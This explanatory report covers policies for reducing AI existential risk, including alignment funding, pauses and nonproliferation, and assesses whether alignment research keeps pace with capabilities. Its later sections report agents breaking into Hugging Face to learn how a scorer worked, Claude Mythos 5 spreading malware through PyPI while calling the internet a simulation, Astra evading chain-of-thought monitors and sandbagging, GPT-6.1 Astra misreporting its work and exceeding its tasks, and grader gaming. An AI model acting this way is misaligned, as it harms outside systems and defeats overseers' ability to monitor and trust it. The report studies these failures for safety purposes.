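# Reducing existential risk from advanced AI: alignment research, nonproliferation and pauses

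## What existential risk from AI means and where policy can act on it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. Most proposals to reduce it take one of three forms: funding research to make AI systems safe, limiting who can build or obtain dangerous systems (as nuclear nonproliferation limits who can build a bomb), and slowing or pausing the development of the most capable systems. AI companies, as well as their critics, now propose a slowdown. A narrower policy would keep AI out of certain weapons decisions.

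An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a future in which AI seizes the Earth and keeps humanity in something like a wildlife refuge. They count this as survival because their definition covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices, but not a world that AI merely governs. The refuge would still be an existential catastrophe under the wider definition above.

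### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both qualify. Developers train such a model by running vast amounts of data through a network of numerical parameters and adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model for its users. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026. A ban on training more capable models would not restrict these requests.

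Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Engineers measure the compute of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would carry out about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days at full capacity. Such chips are scarce and very hard to manufacture, which is why many proposals for controlling AI start with them.

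Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. GPT-6.2 Astra shows a mild alignment failure. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. A small and reversible version happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running the test, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. METR, a non-profit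 that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR judged that they did so mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI traced the break-in to the agents about a week after it ended, then moved to contain them. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

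Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues explain that it worries people because each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner. If the first new model takes 12 months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next, three generations take 21 months instead of 36. A real loop could be much slower, since research also has to wait for chips and for experiments to finish.

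### Two premises and four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for worry to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten human survival. Millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons might be that capable, so superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task) may not be necessary.

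Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the philosophers find four main ways this could happen. In a *technical plateau*, AI never becomes that powerful because the science is too hard. Defenders of this view argue that scaling up language models will not produce planning ability, or that developers will run out of human-written training data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may last for decades, but their own time frame is a few thousand years.

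In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. People would have to agree that the danger is real, resist large profits, and escape a race in which the winner takes the rewards while everyone shares the risk. An accident might shock governments into agreement, as Three Mile Island turned the United States against new nuclear plants. But air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and has produced no comparable ban. The philosophers think an accident is more likely to bring about a ban if it is large, plainly the work of an AI system, and hard to blame on a fixable fault. By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in was a weak warning. AI agents certainly did it, but nobody died, and the break-in was easy to blame on gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures.

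The other two ways apply if AI becomes extremely powerful. Under *alignment*, the systems have no goal that destroying humanity would serve. They could be indifferent to people rather than benevolent. But almost any goal requires scarce resources and freedom from interference, so even an indifferent system has reasons to come into conflict with people. Developers also have little use for an indifferent system and would go on to build one they could put to work.

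In the *oversight* scenario, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human reviewer or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing in any given year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years, but a 98% chance of getting through twenty. Much of the philosophers' pessimism about oversight therefore comes from their choice of time frame, and it matters less for governments deciding what to do before 2050. They also worry that new capabilities may arrive in bursts that existing safeguards cannot handle, and this concern applies over the shorter period too.

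### Where each policy acts

No policy can produce a technical plateau, but a permanent ban is meant to stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Alignment research tries to change AI systems' goals, and oversight research provides the tools to detect and disable dangerous ones.

Nonproliferation makes a ban easier to enforce because fewer organisations can build frontier models. It also guards against a terrorist group obtaining an obedient system, a danger that remains even if AI is aligned with its user's wishes. Limits on AI in weapons belong with oversight, because they restrict what a misaligned system could do before anyone noticed.

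A temporary pause is harder to classify, because the cultural plateau that Cappelen and colleagues describe must last for thousands of years, while a pause of a few years only postpones powerful AI. A pause lowers the risk of extinction if people use the time to make alignment or oversight more likely to succeed, or to agree on something more lasting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for a global halt, reached in stages. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance recommends first building an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down AI projects anywhere. Governments could start building it before agreeing that a halt is necessary. The halt would last until researchers understood AI well enough to build powerful systems safely.

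Policies can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nobody dies, no ban follows, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that accident prevention has a hidden downside, and that some safety work should go into turning accidents, or near-accidents, into support for a ban. The argument is uncomfortable and relies on a doubtful step, since an accident would certainly do harm but might not lead to a ban. They grant that this downside is no reason to let any particular accident happen.

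To compare approaches, the philosopher Leonard Dung has proposed four desiderata:

- **Chance of success:** how likely the approach is to achieve what it sets out to do.
- **Beneficence:** how far it would reduce the risk if it succeeded.
- **Non-maleficence:** how well it avoids doing harm, including by raising the risk in some other way.
- **Beneficial side effects:** what it contributes to other problems.

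A worldwide ban would do well on beneficence and poorly on chance of success. MIRI claims that the monitoring for its off switch would also help against terrorists.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Cappelen and colleagues turn their four ways of surviving into a calculation. Humanity perishes only if all four fail, so

P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

where t, c, a and o are the chances that a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight save humanity, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. They then try out several outlooks.

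| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The inputs are invented, and the results differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The philosophers nonetheless think that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% to get below that figure. Under the formula, halving the chance that any one of the four fails halves the total risk, as long as the other chances stay the same. Even someone who favors alignment and doubts that a ban will ever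 happen would therefore reduce the risk as much by halving the chance that a ban fails as by halving the chance that alignment fails.

Estimates from people who work on AI are almost as scattered. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that month that 10% did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of extinction or something close to it at about 70% in July 2026, according to the blogger gcoleman86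 in *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction*.

Larger panels give lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on the chance that AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts this chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly, and by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%. Hubinger's number for extinction within ten years is more than double what the median expert gives for this smaller catastrophe over a longer period, even assuming rapid progress.

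All of these figures are judgments, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to compute a rate. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a percentage gives scientific authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Benthall (2026) goes further in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* and doubts that the risk is well defined. Risk analysts multiply a hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, and he argues that "AI" is too vague a term to name a hazard. He thinks more mundane harms are far more likely. Other optimists told the L.A. Times that societies usually fix problems as they emerge, as they did with the Y2K computer bug, and that AI would still need people to build and control things in the physical world. Cynics suspect the leading companies of talking up the danger to attract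 regulation that would shut out new competitors.

Benthall's objection weakens the case for the headline percentages. It applies less to a specific hazard, such as agents that break into other companies' computers, because investigators can describe and count such break-ins. When data are missing, a confident low estimate is also no better supported than a high one.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

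Frontier models now do long stretches of skilled technical work with little supervision, though unevenly, and they are speeding up AI research, though people still do a good part of it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, is the company's first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models. Those randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as users of the older Opus 4.6 did in eight.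 METR also estimates that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly threefold, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the same piece, thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that the model falls short of one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. However, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

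According to the insider.gr article, people who feared catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. In 2026 two things they had predicted became visible. AI began to accelerate AI research, which makes it more plausible that AI will become extremely powerful. Agents also acted far outside their authorised scope, which weakens the assurance that powerful systems would stay harmless, although nothing in the Hugging Face case suggests that the agents wanted to hurt people. Statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, show how far opinion moved. In an earlier interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, he said that "we don't have an emergency", only "a line on a graph". In September 2026 he publicly called for slower development. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training that year.

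## Funding alignment research: what the money buys and how much is spent

Funding alignment research is the easiest of these policies to start, because a funder can act alone and nobody has to stop building anything. But the funding lowers risk only if the researchers and compute it pays for produce safety methods and tests, developers adopt them, and this makes the systems people use less dangerous.

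### From a grant to a safer system

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, made its biggest AI safety grant in 2026. It promised $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that works on alignment theory and on experiments to test it. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the group needs. Hiring is an obstacle because Resolution will not match the equity that frontier companies offer, though it pays well above academic and non-profit rates. Money can also be held up at the funder. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its own staff time is the main limit on what it can do.

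Funded research may still fail. Resolution hopes either to speed up progress or to find out why alignment is hard, but the second result would make systems safer only if it persuaded developers to change course. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* warns that methods that work today may not keep working as systems become more capable and autonomous.

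Developers also have to use what the researchers find, but a company racing its competitors has reasons to skip a method that makes its model slower or more expensive. Michael Dickens stresses this step in a review of the field, written for the research group Rethink Priorities but expressing his own views. The review covers 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations, and includes a quick estimate that work on implementation, such as drafting laws and briefing officials, gets less than 10% as much money as research.

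A safety method protects only the systems of developers that adopt it. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to protect because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites research on making such models safer to release. The company had published two open-weight models shortly before.

### What the researchers do

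Some of the money funds new training methods. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed it to follow a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and steer. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

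Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. They hope to detect any dangerous goals that do not show in the model's answers. Interpretability was one of the three largest areas of technical safety research by headcount in 2025.

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves, including when it has a chance to break the rules. Researchers in the related field of AI control assume that a model may be misaligned and look for safeguards that would contain it. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped pioneer this approach.

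Theorists look for reasons to expect a safety method to work on systems that nobody has built yet. Resolution plans to have AI models do part of this work, because it thinks frontier models can now make useful theoretical progress. The economic theorists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, which, unlike people, can be built to forget things.

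### How much money and how many people

Philanthropic funding has grown very fast. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an estimate for 2017 put all spending on AI safety at about $9 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, gives these figures for the largest philanthropic funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
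|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

Including smaller funders, the totals are roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are uncertain because many of the underlying figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The Longview figure for 2026 is an estimate made by doubling the figure for the first half of the year.

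Coefficient Giving's figures are firmer, though self-reported. It says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. These totals cover security and efforts to bring people into the field as well as alignment research. One of the large grants, $68 million over three years, goes to Epoch AI for data and forecasts about AI.

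Government money is much scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million (about $34 million) and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. That total is less than a quarter of the Resolution grant, and £5.6 million of it came from OpenAI. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round, which the institute expected to open in summer 2026. But the institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

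The United States called for similar alignment funding a week before the British launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have since put more than $5 billion into the Genesis Mission, a set of 278 projects that use AI to speed up scientific research. That is nearly 150 times the Alignment Project's budget, but it pays for using AI rather than for making it safe.

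The biggest gap in the figures is the AI companies' own spending on safety. Dickens writes that they invest a significant amount in safety research but gives no total, and the bulletin leaves out their in-house budgets. Without those budgets, outsiders can't work out how much of a company's spending goes to safety and how much to capabilities (making models able to do more). Resolution calls the difference in capital between the non-profits and the frontier companies enormous, and expects its own grant to put it on only a "(closer to) even footing".

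The number of people working on AI safety is also uncertain. By a rough estimate for 2025, about 600 people did technical safety work full-time, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many university researchers and Chinese institutes. It includes 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which reports having recruited more than 100.

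### How much spending would be worthwhile

A budget of $1.8 billion is about 0.006% of the United States' annual output. To assess whether that is too little, the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on preventing one death when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual output per person of about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, paying that sum in instalments would take 5–10% of income a year.

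The argument gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley also conclude, without appealing to the distant future, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only a little of it. Jones writes the condition for the best level of spending as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

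Here s is the share of income to spend, δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption (about 180), and η is the effectiveness of the money, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP. That share falls to about 0.18% if η is ten times smaller and rises to about 15% if η is ten times larger. Nobody has measured η, and Jones chose 0.01 because it seemed plausible.

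In the baseline case of Jones's full model, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives optimal shares between 5.9% and 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, and the optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was small and hard to reduce. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

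These percentages look too high even on the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, but by Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth only about 0.6 years of GDP. The problem seems to be that the formula counts the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Counting all ten years of cost reduces the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline case to zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The 1.8% in the simpler calculation falls to about 0.18%.

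Large budgets can still make sense if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected formula gives about 8% of GDP a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

In practice, funders only have to decide whether to spend the next $1 billion. The lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so an extra $1 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. Useful research could plausibly achieve a reduction that small, though no experiment could detect it.

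A budget of 1% of GDP is much harder to defend. It would be about $290 billion a year, or about $480 million for each of the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 estimate. The field would need to grow for many years before it could use that much money.

### Grants, compute, prizes and mandates

Grants suit research whose outcome nobody can predict, because the researcher gets paid whatever the result, but they depend heavily on the funder's judgment. The UK AI Security Institute narrowed its applications to 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Coefficient Giving has chosen to move quickly, taking 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Fast approval helps if powerful AI is close, but it leaves less time to notice a bad idea.

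Donated compute lets academics run experiments on large models that many of them could not otherwise afford. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers compute worth $50 million a year for five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. But credits cannot pay salaries, and they may tie researchers to the donor's products. Thinking Machines Lab's grants, for example, consist of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its own service. Researchers could avoid this dependence by using government-owned computers, though the government would have to replace the chips as they aged.

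A prize costs the funder little unless somebody succeeds. Prizes work well when judges can recognise success, such as a proved theorem or a broken safeguard, but they work badly for the central problem in alignment because nobody can yet test a method on the future systems it is meant for. Entrants also have to pay their own costs, which favours groups that already have money.

Governments could instead require developers to spend a fixed share of their compute or staff time on safety. This would draw on the organisations with the most resources. OpenAI argues that frontier developers are best placed to do work that needs advanced models and a great deal of compute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But it is difficult to decide what counts as safety work. A company could relabel product reliability work as safety, and an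 outside auditor would struggle to object.

Voluntary promises are even weaker. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence alignment, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Jones raises the possibility of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. Developers would still bear the cost, but someone else would choose the projects.

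### Whether safety research speeds up AI

One serious objection is that alignment research makes AI more capable, or at least more profitable, and so brings the danger sooner. Customers want systems that follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

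Some funders treat the overlap between safety and capabilities research as an advantage. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive. Silverstein and Ganguli will check whether a technical change in their project also speeds up training and improves performance. Nvidia says part of its donation will support a laboratory that explores new AI architectures, and its chief executive says that capability and safety "must advance together".

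The overlap is much smaller in some kinds of research than in others. Testing whether a model will sabotage its user's work does little to make the model more capable, and Resolution has ruled out large training runs. Defenders can also reply that companies would develop the profitable techniques anyway, so outside researchers only slightly hasten their arrival. That reply is reasonable for most projects but weak for a rare breakthrough, which could matter more than all the others combined. Funders who take the objection seriously can ask whether each proposal would do more to help people control a model than to help them build a stronger one.

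A related complaint is that companies fund safety research as public relations. OpenAI's contribution makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wants to support ideas from outside the frontier laboratories. It also says that its money does not influence which projects the fund chooses. If that is true, OpenAI's motive does not make the research any less useful.

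The complaint is stronger if legislators accept such gifts as a substitute for rules. Dickens says that AI companies' spending on policy is mostly counterproductive, because most of their lobbying opposes safety regulation. Researchers funded from elsewhere can also investigate the companies more easily, as Redwood's chief scientist did when he helped examine the Hugging Face break-in.

Dickens would put the next dollar into advocacy rather than technical research. He argues that advocacy is more neglected, that researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment, and that regulation is popular with the public even though Congress has resisted it. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Dickens admits that advocacy can backfire, and that people he respects expect it to.

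His review is stronger evidence that adoption is underfunded than that research is overfunded. He spent three months on it, has no background in policy, and did not seriously try to measure how much money each receives. He also chose not to look for promising alignment projects, partly because other grantmakers were already doing so.

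## Whether alignment research is keeping up with AI capabilities

Alignment research has to stay ahead of the systems it is meant to make safe, however much funders spend on it. A developer about to train a new model can say the research is keeping up only if it has methods it has good reason to think will work on that model, and tests that would reveal if they had failed. Without such tests, nobody can tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when someone is checking.

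Alignment research can fall behind capabilities even if models fail less often per task. If a new model oversteps its instructions half as often per task as the last one, but customers give it four times as many tasks, the number of oversteps doubles. Each one may also do more harm because the model is more capable. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, justified pausing some of the company's work by recalling its promise to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

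### Agents that repair known failures

The best recent evidence of progress comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten alignment failures that public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can already measure. They had each team of agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, reduce one of these failures in a small open-weight model. The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

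Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results. Each would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, train the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and have a separate program score it. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers or training on the benchmark questions.

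The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the training closed:

closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. They also excluded methods that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

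For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly persisted in tests with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the agents did not eliminate the failures. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another.

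Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for methods. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. With up to eight hours each, they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, every human idea either scored zero or did too much damage to the model's other abilities.

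Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing how they performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. And researchers at frontier companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than the 28 in the study. Chen and colleagues instead propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, or about $4 an hour each, before the cost of chips, whereas the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

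Another of their tests comes closer to what developers need, which is for one model to help align a more capable successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced training data that brought this version to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit. Anthropic calls the results early positive signals and says that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks.

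The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result better. Researchers had already identified all ten failures and worked out how to measure them. Without a benchmark for a failure, an agent has no measure to optimise. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

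### What developers found in their own models

Developers also report that their newest models behave better on average. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit and was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse.

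But such tests have missed serious failures. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

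Throughout, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task.

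Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the incident as harmless. Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

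Models' written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to their behaviour. Frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which developers use other AI systems to check for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring.

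Astra also relies less on its chain of thought. Transformer reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra could, without writing out any reasoning, solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. This makes the favourable figures for Astra harder to interpret. If OpenAI's flags depend partly on the chain of thought, some of the fall in flags could be because the chain of thought reveals less.

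At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. The two findings may be connected, since a model that keeps trying after the permitted methods fail has more opportunities to use forbidden ones. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but whatever in its training had made GPT-6 Astra better behaved than Sol did not keep the next version within its limits.

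Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 again rates the risk of catastrophic misalignment as low. But in tests of agents without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, so the same willingness to help may explain both results.

### Having AI do the research

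If alignment research is falling behind because there are too few researchers, AI agents could make up for the shortage. A developer would align one model and check it carefully, then run many copies of it alongside human researchers to work out how to align the next, stronger model. That model would help align its successor, and so on.

Parts of this plan already work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents outperformed human researchers in studying how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But the complete plan is still some way off. In September, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was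 far from able to replace its research scientists.

The main difficulty with automating alignment research is that people would have to judge work they may not be able to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways it could fail. A misaligned agent could sabotage the research. The agents and their human colleagues could fail to find a solution, but they would at least know they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain a critical error that nobody notices, so the developer goes ahead with a misaligned model, confident that it is safe. The paper focuses on the third possibility, which doesn't require any agent to have bad intentions.

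The danger is greatest in work that calls for judgment and has no clear right answer. An agent can count how often a model obeys a jailbreak, but it is much harder to decide whether a result from a small model will hold for a far more capable one, or whether a set of tests has left out an important situation. Adding more agents as reviewers may not help, because copies of one model can share the same blind spot. If ten reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing an error, the chance that all of them miss it is about six in a million if they are independent, but could still be 30% if they share a blind spot.

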